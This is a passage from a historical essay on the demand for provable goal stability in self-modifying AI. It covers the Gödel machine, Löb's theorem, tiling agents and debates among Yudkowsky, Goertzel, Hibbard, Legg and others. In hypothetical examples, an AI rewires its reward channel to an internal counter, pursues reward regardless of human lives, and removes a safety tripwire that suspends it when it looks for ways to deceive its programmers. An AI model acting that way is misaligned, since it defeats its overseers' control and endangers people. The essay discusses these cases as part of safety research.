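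Yudkowsky overstated part of this. Schmidhuber had already included rules for probability among the machine's axioms. As an example of the kind of theorem they should allow, he gave one stating that at some time within the next 15,597 steps, a particular input would have a probability above 99.8%. Proving a statement about a probability is ordinary mathematics. But Schmidhuber did not list all the axioms or use them to evaluate a new proof searcher. He wrote that the axioms must be strong enough to permit proofs of the target theorem, and left open whether a given machine would ever find one.

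The designers could add an axiom that an equivalent but faster verifier always raises expected utility. The axiom might not cause trouble with Löb's theorem, because it does not state that everything provable is true. But the designers would then be vouching for the rewrite themselves. The axiom would also be false for a machine that got electric shocks from rewriting itself.

Dai accepted that his version would miss improvements that its axioms could not justify, and that the AI might be unable to correct a mistake in those axioms. He also worried that the designers would define the utility function carelessly, and did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky called this "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", though he did not assume that a Friendly AI would need a utility function. He thought it unfair to blame Schmidhuber for the omission unless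 Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

Goertzel took the missed improvements as a reason to consider AIs that can hold contradictory beliefs. He thought chance or experience might lead such an AI to ideas that did not follow from its initial axioms, although he saw obvious risks. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be *paraconsistent*, or able to contain a contradiction without being able to prove everything from it. He pointed out that if 2 + 2 were 5, people would not conclude that Gertrude Stein was Queen of England. But he thought a contradiction should always count as a mistake. An inconsistent system may prove more than a consistent one, but this is an advantage only if it tends to prove things that are useful and true.

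In the same message, he complained that he had not seen how the Gödel machine decides which proofs to try. Schmidhuber's paper does describe how the searcher divides its time among proof techniques. Yudkowsky may have meant, correctly, that the machine does not initially choose proofs by their expected usefulness.

### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

The argument resumed on LessWrong after Yudkowsky spoke about the problem at the 2011 Singularity Summit. One participant in the discussion of *AI reflection problem* thought that Dai had solved the problem in 2004, and asked why Yudkowsky was still talking about it. Another answered that an AI using Dai's method could copy its theorem prover but not the rule that allowed it to make the copy. The rule would be to do whatever is good if the axioms are consistent, and the AI could not prove that following this rule is good without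 assuming that the axioms are consistent. Yudkowsky's reply to Dai was much the same.

A third commenter thought that Löb's theorem might be a distraction. Because the target theorem already allows for later rewrites, the machine's first rewrite would probably look like a jump straight to the best strategy. The commenter wondered whether the machine would ever find even one such rewrite. In a simple case, where a lever gave the maximum possible reward, the machine could prove that it should become a program that always pressed the lever. But if the best strategy was impossible to compute, or could not be proved best from the axioms, the search might go on forever, and Löb's theorem would be only one of many possible reasons for that failure.

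The same commenter asked why anyone needed a machine that could rewrite all of itself. A fixed program could search for proofs and use them to replace a second program, possibly a self-modifying one, that acted in the world. The fixed program would find easy speed-ups for the second program without proving anything about its own reliability. Like Yudkowsky's patch, this design gives up full self-modification. It also needs a way to stop the second program from damaging the computer that the first one runs on. A reply suggested that any solution to this problem would force the fixed program to reason about itself.

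Schmidhuber's target theorem offers one way around the problem, because it compares the new program directly with the old one. If both rely on the same axioms, an error in those axioms might do similar harm to both. The machine might then be able to prove that the new program is better without proving that either is reliable. A commenter who noticed this did not consider it a solution, because the machine might rewrite itself into a certain AI but not hand over control to the same AI by any other route.

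Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI concluded in 2014 that the obstacle does apply. They studied AIs that have a default action and depart from it only after checking a proof that another action is at least as good. A Gödel machine is roughly an AI of this kind whose default is to remain a Gödel machine. It cannot prove its own axioms consistent, so if it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it cannot justify the change by trusting the new machine's proofs.

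They also argued that the machine could not prove any action strictly better than carrying on as before, because it could not prove that its axioms were consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might find a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible program, and no other action could have a better result.

The letter-sorting example shows that this second argument is too strong. In it, the machine calculated the most it could earn by waiting, even if the next rewrite was perfect, and the available rewrite earned more. This would still be true if a faulty proof led to the perfect program, so the machine could justify switching without proving its axioms consistent.

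But this kind of calculation doesn't help much with a new version whose main advantage is that it will make better rewrites later. Löb's theorem rules out the most natural justification for such a change, which is that the new version will only do what it has proved to be useful, though it doesn't show that such changes can never be justified. A seed AI would need to make them repeatedly.

### Did the Gödel machine change Yudkowsky's mind?

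The Gödel machine can't have caused Yudkowsky to lose confidence in his 2001 design. He dated that change to late 2002, and Schmidhuber first released his paper on 25 September 2003. Yudkowsky may have misremembered the date, but in May 2003, more than four months before the paper appeared, he admitted to Hibbard in a reply to criticism of the Institute that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete (Yudkowsky, 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*).

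The Gödel machine paper appeared early enough to have influenced Yudkowsky's demand for proof, which he was making by May 2004, eight months later. The AI he described in that month's chat resembles a Gödel machine, since it too would need a proof before it changed itself. By October he knew the design well enough to suggest amendments, so he may have read about it before May.

However, nothing he wrote in those eight months shows that he had, and he could have found the idea elsewhere. Computer scientists had been proving programs correct for decades, and reading Jaynes had already drawn him to exact reasoning. Yudkowsky also wanted proof that the invariant would survive every change, whereas a Gödel machine proves that a change is useful.

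Yudkowsky said in the thread that he had used the machine "only to clarify the nature of the challenge". He was explaining why he did not want a repair for that particular design, so the remark is weak evidence about where his ideas came from. But it fits how he used the example, because Schmidhuber had specified the conditions for a rewrite precisely enough for Yudkowsky to find the step at which the machine would have to trust its own proofs.

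The 2001 design had a similar circularity, but it had no formal rules for what the AI could conclude, so no one could prove whether the circularity would cause harm.

The example also exposed a problem in Yudkowsky's more recent plan. In May, he had written in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that keeping an invariant was "relatively straightforward" in theory. Five months later, he thought the trouble with the Gödel machine reflected "a very deep AI challenge". If each new version of the AI in the May plan uses proofs to decide which changes are safe, the old version has to show that whatever the new one proves safe really is safe. He had probably not seen in May how serious this problem was.

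In the thread he asked for any existing literature on the problem, and he was still calling for proof in January 2005.

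## What exactly was to be proved by 2006, and was proof needed?

Yudkowsky posted *Technical definitions of FAI* to SL4 on 21 January 2005, three months after the thread about the Gödel machine. He described what a solution to the difficulty he had raised in that thread should achieve, but did not offer one.

### Friendliness as an invariant

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing vague models from technical ones. A technical model puts almost all its probability on a small share of the possible outcomes. A forecaster with such a model might predict four to five millimetres of rain rather than "changeable weather". Yudkowsky wanted an accurate technical model of a Friendly AI, one that put essentially all its probability on Friendly outcomes, given the AI's starting code and data and assuming its chips worked as their designer claimed.

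He still did not assume perfect hardware and wanted the system to survive a single wrong bit. He cited *Nanosystems*, in which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler describes a mechanical logic unit built from unreliable atoms, with a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

To get this assurance, designers would write the model down explicitly and ask the AI to verify its own code. Yudkowsky therefore defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". In 2001 he had defined Friendly AI by what it does for people. The new definition mentions neither people nor benefit, so an AI that provably kept making paperclips forever would satisfy it. He knew this, and said that he had not addressed how to choose the right invariant.

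He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which someone could prove that a self-improving optimiser stays within them.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an optimiser that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a formal procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant and verifying the translation.
4. "Intend something good."

For the second problem, he allowed the AI's proof to be conditional. The AI might prove that it was stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, was consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an AI that reasoned in Peano arithmetic could not prove that Peano arithmetic was consistent, and assuming so would not be enough to overcome the limit set by Löb's theorem.

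### A true theorem about the wrong thing

Yudkowsky used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, to illustrate the third problem. He imagined a buildable version that provably kept the invariant "maximize reward channel" through every rewrite. Its programmers picture themselves pressing a big green button attached to the AI when it does well.

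The AI might make the reward channel refer to an internal counter, which is much easier to increase than the number of times people press a button. The counter would still match the formal definition of "reward channel", so the theorem would still be true, but the programmers would have "proved something unhelpful". Even if the channel stayed attached to the button, the AI would use everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, with no regard for human lives.

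The goal is stable here, since every version of the AI has the same one. The problem is that the programmers imagined a button but wrote a definition that also fits a counter. Yudkowsky wanted a stronger link between intention and invariant than a programmer "just writing down something" and hoping. He proposed to treat the programmers' fallible minds as part of the process that produces the AI. The AI would examine that whole process and report anything in it that a human would call a mistake. It would also check the checking procedure itself, to confirm that it was what people had intended. He admitted that he was still trying to work out how to do this.

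For this part he would have accepted a probability of about 90%, well short of the near-certainty he expected for transistors. This limits how much proof could add. If there is a 90% chance that the invariant matches the programmers' intention, and a 99.9999% chance that the AI then keeps the invariant forever, the chance that both go well is still just under 90%. Proof would improve the part that was already much more reliable. It could still be worthwhile, because a mismatch between intention and invariant happens once, at the start, while the AI might lose its goals at any rewrite.

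As in the 2001 design, the AI treats its instructions as evidence of what its programmers meant. By 2005, Yudkowsky wanted to state formally how it would use that evidence.

### How engineers prove a chip correct

Yudkowsky presented the idea to a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) answered people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code and break any constraint. He first gave the old reply that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die.

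Yudkowsky then asked, "But what if I try to modify myself, and make a mistake?" The argument about the pill doesn't cover mistakes. *Creating Friendly AI* had left the same gap, and he now proposed to fill it with proof.

His model was the computer chip. A manufacturer can't send out a patch for a faulty chip with 155 million transistors, and testing can't cover every case. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Engineers therefore prove such designs correct. A human chooses the next *lemma*, an intermediate result toward the final theorem. A complex theorem-proving program then finds a formal proof of the lemma, and a simple verifier checks every step.

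An invented example shows how a human can make the search for a proof feasible. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, and a program could apply any of ten rules at each step. Trying all 10³⁰ sequences would take about 30 trillion years at a billion sequences per second. If an engineer sees two lemmas that break the proof into three parts of ten steps each, the program has only 3 × 10¹⁰ sequences to try, which takes half a minute. Mistaken lemmas would do no harm, because the program would fail to prove them.

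Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI modifying its own code might invent large designs as a human engineer does, without searching through every possibility, and verify them as reliably as a machine does. He meant proof to supplement insight. In the memory module example, the AI's understanding of what sorting is for would still lead it to try merging short lists. It would then prove that the new routine always returns the same cases in the right order.

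Yudkowsky thus kept the idea that an AI should understand its own design after he had rejected most of the document in which he developed it. In June 2006, while arguing with Hibbard about a draft of the chapter, he said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would call correct, except perhaps one standard piece of mathematics (Hibbard, 2006, *Two draft papers*). He did think that some of its criticisms of other methods still held. These remarks are better evidence of how much his views had changed than the essays he wrote two years later, because here he was not trying to tell a story about himself.

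In the chapter, Yudkowsky claimed only that machine-checked proof was "one way" an AI might remain knowably stable in its goals, and he said he would not explore it in detail. He referred readers to Schmidhuber for a related idea but did not mention there the obstacle he had found in it. He wanted the passage to get people to study the problem before they declared it impossible.

### What "provable" meant

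Yudkowsky used "provable" in a narrower sense than many readers assumed. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints a message from September 2005 in which he explained that the critical property of a proof is that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. "There are no independent sources of failure", he wrote. He did not claim that a proof gives certainty, because the axioms might be inconsistent. By contrast, someone who reasons informally and gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 steps without an error.

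Yudkowsky also limited the proof to events inside the computer, as he had in the chat of May 2004. *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010) discussed "provably Friendly AI", and Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proof would concern only the AI's cognitive processes. It would show that the AI "will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs" and will preserve this entire property, including the requirement to preserve it, as it modifies itself.

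This has the form of a proof by induction, the method that establishes something for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and passes from each to the next. Say that an AI has property P if it chooses the actions that it believes will best serve a fixed goal and never installs a new version of itself that lacks P. Let A₀ be the first version, A₁ the version that replaces it, and so on:

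P(A₀), and for every k, P(Aₖ) → P(Aₖ₊₁). Therefore P(Aₙ) for every n.

The programmers would prove that the first version has P. The second half of the definition supplies the step from each version to the next. This step is difficult because P refers to itself and each version needs a way to establish that its successor has P, and Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way to do so.

The words "given its beliefs" limit what the theorem guarantees. If someone feeds false accident figures to the traffic controller whose supergoal is fewer accidents, it may send cars to the more dangerous side of the road without violating the theorem. The theorem does rule out the fault described earlier, in which the controller accidentally stores "send cars to the right" as a supergoal. But it doesn't rule out the AI that redesigns its memory and stops retrieving accident records. That AI still tries to prevent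 every accident it can foresee, so it still has property P, although it foresees fewer of them after each rewrite. To exclude this, the designers would also have to include a standard for how the AI forms its beliefs.

In another respect, P requires less of an AI than Schmidhuber's target theorem does. The Gödel machine could not adopt the postcode method of sorting letters, because it could not prove that the method would earn more points. An AI with property P could adopt it on the basis of past results, as long as it could prove that the new solver would not change its goal. In a December 2008 post that MIRI also quotes, Yudkowsky wrote of self-modifications that were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", and the second standard is easier to meet.

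Cryptographers had already learned how much a proof can leave out. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only by factoring a very large number, which mathematicians believe to be impractical. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system would be much easier to break if an attacker could trick a user into decrypting a text the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover this attack. This is the same kind of failure as the reward counter. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007, Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later other researchers broke the scheme and found an error in the proof.

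In an article, MIRI concluded that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because the specification or the proof might contain a mistake. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase. The article at first reported no example of Yudkowsky using it, but a note added in October 2014 lists several similar phrases he had used, including "provably correct Friendly AI". Such wording makes it understandable that some readers expected a guarantee.

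MIRI held that an AI proved correct might work and that one not proved correct definitely wouldn't. The cryptographic examples support the first claim, which is cautious. The second is much bolder, and Yudkowsky's main argument for it was that small risks accumulate.

### A billion chances to fail

Yudkowsky restated his 2008 argument about a billion self-modifications in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Institute that had appeared by January 2013. He wrote that the real aim of Friendly AI research was to avoid a separate chance of damaging the goal system at each self-modification, not to reach "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". Over a billion modifications, he argued, any such chance would add up to near-certain failure.

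If each change independently damages the goals with probability p, the probability that at least one of n changes does so is:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ. For a billion changes, the results are:

| Risk per change | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.995% |
| 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% |
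| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% |

So Yudkowsky exaggerated when he said that any independent risk in each change would add up to certain doom. That is true if the changes go on forever, but over a billion changes the total risk stays small if the risk per change is small enough. His practical point still holds, because testing could not establish that the risk per change was that small.

Proof helps by making the risks of separate changes depend on each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the axioms, the verifier or the definition of the goal is flawed, and nothing else can fail. The AI then has at most a 5% chance of losing its goals, whether it makes one change or a billion, because every change relies on the same assumptions. Yudkowsky thought such proof was feasible because an AI's first modifications would happen inside a computer chip, where events are almost perfectly predictable.

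The formula assumes that the risk is constant and that failures are independent, but neither has to be true. If the risk starts at 0.5% and halves with every change, the total never exceeds 1%, even if the failures are related. But the risk would then have to be about one in 100 million by the twentieth change, and about one in 100 trillion by the fortieth. It is hard to see how an AI's judgement could be that reliable unless the AI had found something very like proof.

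A slower decline might be enough. If the risk at the nth change is 0.5% divided by n, the chance of any failure in a billion changes is only about 10%. The designers also have some control over the number of changes. An AI that makes ten large revisions, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, has about a 1% chance of failure. In using the figure of a billion, Yudkowsky assumes that the AI rewrites itself constantly with nobody checking the changes.

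Probability theory offers a more general alternative, the *supermartingale*. This is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. Let R be a danger score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the AI has permanently lost its goals. If the designers can ensure that

E[Rₖ₊₁ | everything up to k] ≤ Rₖ

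for every change k, the chance that the AI ever loses its goals is at most R₀, the score at the start. For example, suppose the score starts at 1/128, and each change either doubles it or reduces it to zero, with equal probability. The AI loses its goals only if the score doubles seven times in a row, which has a probability of 1/128. Half of the changes made along the way increase the danger, yet the total risk is under 1% however long the process continues. An AI could aim for something like this by making a risky change only when it expected to learn enough from it to reduce later risks by at least as much.

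The mathematics is sound, but nobody knew how to measure the danger score it relies on, or how to show that a real AI's changes would not raise that score on average. Statistics from earlier versions would not be enough, since each rewrite may put the AI in a situation unlike any in which people have tested it. So the compounding argument shows that an AI which rewrites itself indefinitely needs something to stop its risks from accumulating, but not that only proof can do this. In 2006 proof was the best-understood candidate, because engineers were already using it to check chip designs.

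### Did Gödel or the halting problem rule it out?

Several critics thought the proof was impossible in principle. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) called the provable invariant an interesting idea but complained that the Institute had published no details. He argued that any such proof would have to take place in a formal system, and so would be subject to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He also cited the mathematician Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human. An AI subject to a formal proof would probably have to be such a machine.

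The complaint about details was fair. The argument from Gödel is weaker, because even if some truths are unprovable, this one may not be. Designers can look for an AI whose stability they can prove and ignore the rest. Even if Penrose is right, his argument would apply to an AI that believed only what it could deduce, and an AI doesn't have to be like that for its stability to be provable. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move, even though the program chooses its moves by guesswork.

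Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to an objection based on the halting problem. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it correctly performs even simple multiplication. Yudkowsky wrote that engineers still make chips that multiply because they deliberately use designs they can understand. Likewise, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will carry 30 tons without knowing whether an arbitrary heap of steel would.

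*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) later showed formally that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial standard of alignment. It also showed that designers can assemble unlimited numbers of provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Proof is therefore possible in principle, though it remains open whether any AI built this way would be intelligent enough to matter.

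In his doctoral thesis, Legg proved that very powerful programs for predicting sequences exist but must be complex, and that beyond a certain point mathematicians cannot discover them by proof, because of Gödel incompleteness. The blogger Artir describes this result in *on the possible futility of friendly ai research* (2016) and infers that the first superintelligence would probably come from tinkering and that nobody would be able to prove it Friendly. Legg had once sketched a proof that provably Friendly AI was impossible, but the sketch did not hold up.

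A reader of Artir's post suggested a way around the thesis. Even if researchers cannot prove that an AI is powerful, they could still prove that if it is powerful, it is safe. This fits what Yudkowsky was asking for, since property P concerns what the AI tries to do, not how well it succeeds. But the approach would not help if every AI powerful enough to matter were too complicated for anyone to prove even that.

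### Goertzel on the world outside the computer

Once Yudkowsky had corrected him, Goertzel separated "internally" Friendly AI, whose reasoning provably aims at the right goal, from "physically" Friendly AI, which actually does people good. The first interested him mainly as a step towards the second, which he thought even harder. As an extreme example, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. Switching on an AI that intelligent would then get everyone killed, even if its goal were right.

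A proof about the physical world would also depend on current physics. Goertzel pointed out that someone in the 1800s could have used the accepted physics of the time to prove that nuclear weapons were impossible. He also worried that an AI might come to contain more information than any set of axioms a human could comprehend, so people could not follow proofs about much of its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's narrower claim avoids the aliens and the physics but guarantees less. He answered doubts about feasibility in his September 2005 message. No known program could prove a processor correct unaided within the age of the universe, yet people managed it by choosing the lemmas. He hoped that provable rewrites would become manageable in the same way once an AI could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He conceded that this would take a full AI, and added that he was trying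 to design one. His hope is reasonable for the later rewrites, but the programmers would still have to prove the first version stable before they had such an AI to help them.

Goertzel proposed to settle for "predictably beneficial" AI, meaning AI that was statistically likely to be beneficial given what people knew about it and the world. His AI would try both to achieve a goal, subject to some constraints, and to keep its success at that goal easy to estimate. It would therefore have a reason to stay understandable as it grew. But it would also modify the world to make its success easier to estimate, and one way to make the future more predictable is to make people simpler. Goertzel's constraints would have to rule this out, which brings back the problem of specifying them correctly.

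Goertzel later wrote in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument that AI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to disaster. He had to construct one himself, and one of its steps was a hard takeoff. By then Yudkowsky had published pieces of the argument in mailing-list messages and blog posts. The 2006 chapter was the obvious place for a full version, but its passage on proof does not explain why a less exact method would fail.

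### Hibbard's learned values

Hibbard told Yudkowsky in June 2006 that a provable invariant seemed hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, which thrives on random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and he thought "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do.

The crazy ideas are less of a problem than Hibbard supposed, because requiring a proof doesn't restrict where ideas come from. An AI could generate rewrites at random and install only those that passed the verifier. He disagreed more deeply with Yudkowsky about what the AI would learn to value.

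Yudkowsky asked him to imagine an AI that learns from pictures labelled "plus" if they show smiling people and "minus" if they show dogs, cats, boats or cars. Once it is superintelligent, the AI comes across galaxies, molecular factories and tiny smiley faces. It can easily tell a smiley face from a person. But the original examples fit both a rule that counts smiley faces as "plus" and a rule that doesn't, and more computing power will not reveal which one the programmers meant.

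Hibbard replied that people overwhelmingly agree about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify things as people do if its training rewarded it for agreeing with them. Yudkowsky thought this raised the same question again, since the AI would also have to learn what counts as agreement, and might settle on tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, but it doesn't support the demand for proof. An AI could provably preserve a learned rule that counts smiley faces as people, and the error would be worse because it was permanent. This difficulty falls under the third of his 2005 problems, on which he had made no more visible progress than Hibbard. If anything, it supports Hibbard's wish for an AI that keeps learning from people and lets them correct it.

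Hibbard had also objected to working out humanity's wishes once and arriving at a "final" state. All of history suggested to him that there would always be room for further progress, and he preferred a continuing interaction between the AI and humanity. An invariant is compatible with this objection, because a fixed rule can let an AI's goals change as people's values change. A driver who always obeys the posted speed limit, for example, follows one rule at many different speeds. In June 2004, Yudkowsky had already said that the AI's relation to human decisions should stay fixed and that its particular goals could change. The danger is that the designers might define that relation wrongly, and an AI with provably stable goals would then keep their error uncorrected.

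### Theory before design

Legg had warned against theorising without a concrete AI design. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky replied that he was not working on a safety component for somebody else's machine. He described Friendly AI problems as ordinary AI problems with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable, and said that doing the right thing was what the whole AI did, not the job of a separate module.

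That answers the suspicion that Yudkowsky was ignoring AI design, but it makes his timetable harder to meet. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many around the world, and that it had taken on a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. Legg therefore wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, even if that only meant a machine that would probably kill everyone instead of one that almost certainly would. He argued that provably safe designs would not matter much "if we're already dead" by the time they were ready.

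Another commenter tried to resolve the disagreement by using "provably" more loosely. The commenter argued that if someone knows a plan has a 1% chance of success, the plan is "provably" safe with a 1% chance, and people should use it if the alternative is almost certain doom. This is good advice, but it gives up the formal meaning of proof. It requires only good reasons for any estimate of safety, and Legg had no cause to reject that requirement.

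### The case for imperfect safety

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala developed Legg's point into a proposal. They expected that a team willing to use imperfect, heuristic techniques would beat one that insisted on pure theory. They concluded that the world would need imperfect safety measures for imperfect AIs, and that somebody should work on these alongside the theory. The measures might include ways to confine an AI before it took off, or to prevent undesirable behaviour in systems that nobody fully understood.

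Fox and Sotala compared a 10% chance of achieving complete safety with a 40% chance of achieving measures that were 40% safe. Multiplying gives an overall chance of safety of 10% for the first strategy and 16% for the second. Yudkowsky answered that he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had none. If he was right, the comparison was between 10% and zero. With Fox and Sotala's other figures unchanged, the second strategy gives a higher chance of safety only if the measures are more than 25% safe.

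The two sides were closer than the tone of the discussion suggested. Fox and Sotala accepted that pure theory could be the right choice, even with little chance of success, if the first general AI was certain to take off very soon afterwards, but they denied that anyone knew this. If progress was slower, early AIs might serve as test subjects or even help with the theory. They also thought that a provably Friendly design would need the imperfect measures too, because its builders would have to make compromises when turning the theory into a working program, and the proof might be wrong.

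Yudkowsky's best argument against them was that a researcher who is content with a 40% chance of success will never examine a design closely enough to discover that its real chance is close to zero. He recommended isolating one part of the problem and finding a solution known to work. His argument is a good reason to hold research to a high standard, but it doesn't follow that people about to run a dangerous AI should refuse a safeguard because it might fail.

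A commenter in the same discussion proposed several layers of protection. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. Another commenter objected that a superhuman AI might find a single flaw that defeated all of them at once, so the failure rates could not simply be multiplied. The first replied that the other was assuming the AI had magical powers, and that extra layers would add at least some safety.

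Yudkowsky allowed for these measures as fallbacks. Programmers might install a tripwire that suspended the AI when it began to look for ways to deceive them. This would give them a chance to notice that their whole approach was unsafe and abandon it, and he warned against patching the AI and carrying on. But the AI could remove the tripwire the next time it rewrote itself. For the tripwire to last, the AI would have to prefer suspension in those circumstances to whatever it would otherwise have done, and every later version would have to keep that preference. He called this a hard open problem. A safeguard meant to make up for the lack of a proof would therefore need goal stability too, at least once the AI could rewrite itself without its programmers' help.

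## What did the mathematical programme produce?

Yudkowsky described the difficulty with the Gödel machine in October 2004 but did not publish a long treatment of it until June 2013. In March 2013, when he announced a related result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the main online account he could offer readers was still his short talk at the Singularity Summit.

In the June announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky credited the research to himself and Marcello Herreshoff. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano had helped refine it at a workshop in November 2012, and a second workshop followed in April 2013. He did not say when he and Herreshoff had started, so it is unclear how much of the work dates from the years just after the 2004 thread.

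In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, attributed the delay to the strategy research, community-building and rationality training that had kept the organisation busy for most of its history. Other groups had since taken over that work, he said in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* takes the word "tiling" from a floor on which the same tile repeats. An agent *tiles* if how it makes decisions leads it to approve new agents that decide in much the same way and have similar goals.

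The simplest candidate has a goal and a formal system T, and acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action serves the goal. Suppose machine A works in a post office and must never cause a letter to be shredded. It can easily prove that moving a letter from the belt to a tray is safe. It then considers building machine B, which follows the same rule but works faster.

Agent A cannot list everything its successor B will do, and would have little need for B if it could. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* therefore requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. By reading B's code, A can establish that B acts only after proving that an action shreds no letters. But if B uses the same formal system as A, Löb's theorem prevents A from proving that whatever B proves is true. The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty.

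Fallenstein and Soares show that if designers added the missing premise as an axiom, Löb's theorem would let an agent prove that every possible action is at least as good as its default one. If the default is to leave a letter on the belt, the agent could prove that burning the letter is no worse.

### Three generations

The obvious workaround is to give each machine a slightly weaker formal system than its builder's. T₀ is standard set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. T₁ adds axioms to T₀ stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ extends T₁ in the same way.

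| Machine | Formal system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | B, which uses T₁ |
| B | T₁ | C, which uses T₀ |
| C | T₀ | None, by this argument |

A reads B's code and sees that B acts only on proofs in T₁. The axioms of T₂ state that these proofs are sound, so A approves B. B may build another machine, but A does not have to examine that machine. If T₁ proves that building it will shred no letters, T₂ implies that this is true.

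B then approves C by the same argument. C can still sort letters, because it can check for itself that putting a letter in a tray is harmless. But C cannot approve even a machine D that runs the same program on a faster chip, because D also uses T₀ and C has no axiom stating that T₀'s proofs are true.

An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times in this way. Running out of levels need not be a practical problem, because designers could start with a billion levels, enough for the billion self-modifications in Yudkowsky's argument. The systems are all consistent if set theory remains consistent when one adds an axiom that a very large infinite set exists, an assumption mathematicians commonly make for such purposes.

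The defect is that each machine must use weaker axioms than its builder did, though nothing about its work calls for this. An engineer can replace a calculator with an identical one without giving up an axiom. A theory of self-modification that requires weaker axioms at each step is probably missing something about how a reasoner can trust another of equal strength.

### Trusting an equal

Trusting an equal too readily causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later.

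The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

This argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning, so replacing formal proof with something looser might not stop the agent from putting off the button press forever. An agent that uses standard set theory avoids this mistake because, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove that its later self's arguments are sound, so it cannot justify waiting. It then presses the button if that is its default action. A solution has to let the agent approve a harmless rewrite without also letting it delay forever.

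Benja Fallenstein found a partial solution in 2013, an endless sequence of formal systems in which each can prove that the next is trustworthy. An agent can use the first system, its successor the second, and so on, without running out of systems. All the systems prove only true statements. But each can prove the next trustworthy only for claims that a checkable condition holds at every point in time, such as "up to time t, no machine has shredded a letter". The proof does not cover "this letter will eventually arrive", because no finite wait can show that claim to be false. The button agent's goal is of this second kind.

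To cover a wider range of goals, Fallenstein and Soares made later rewards count for less. If the first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, everything after the tenth step counts for at most 1/1,024 of the total. The agent can then compare two actions over a limited period and allow for the small amount that might come afterwards, which is a comparison Fallenstein's systems can handle. Postponing a delivery also reduces its value, so waiting is no longer as good as acting.

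Their main result is that an agent can justify a rewrite that leaves its basic design intact if the agent's description of the environment is right, the new default is at least as good as the old one, and the agent has a suitable reason to trust the new system's proofs. They only outlined the version with discounted rewards.

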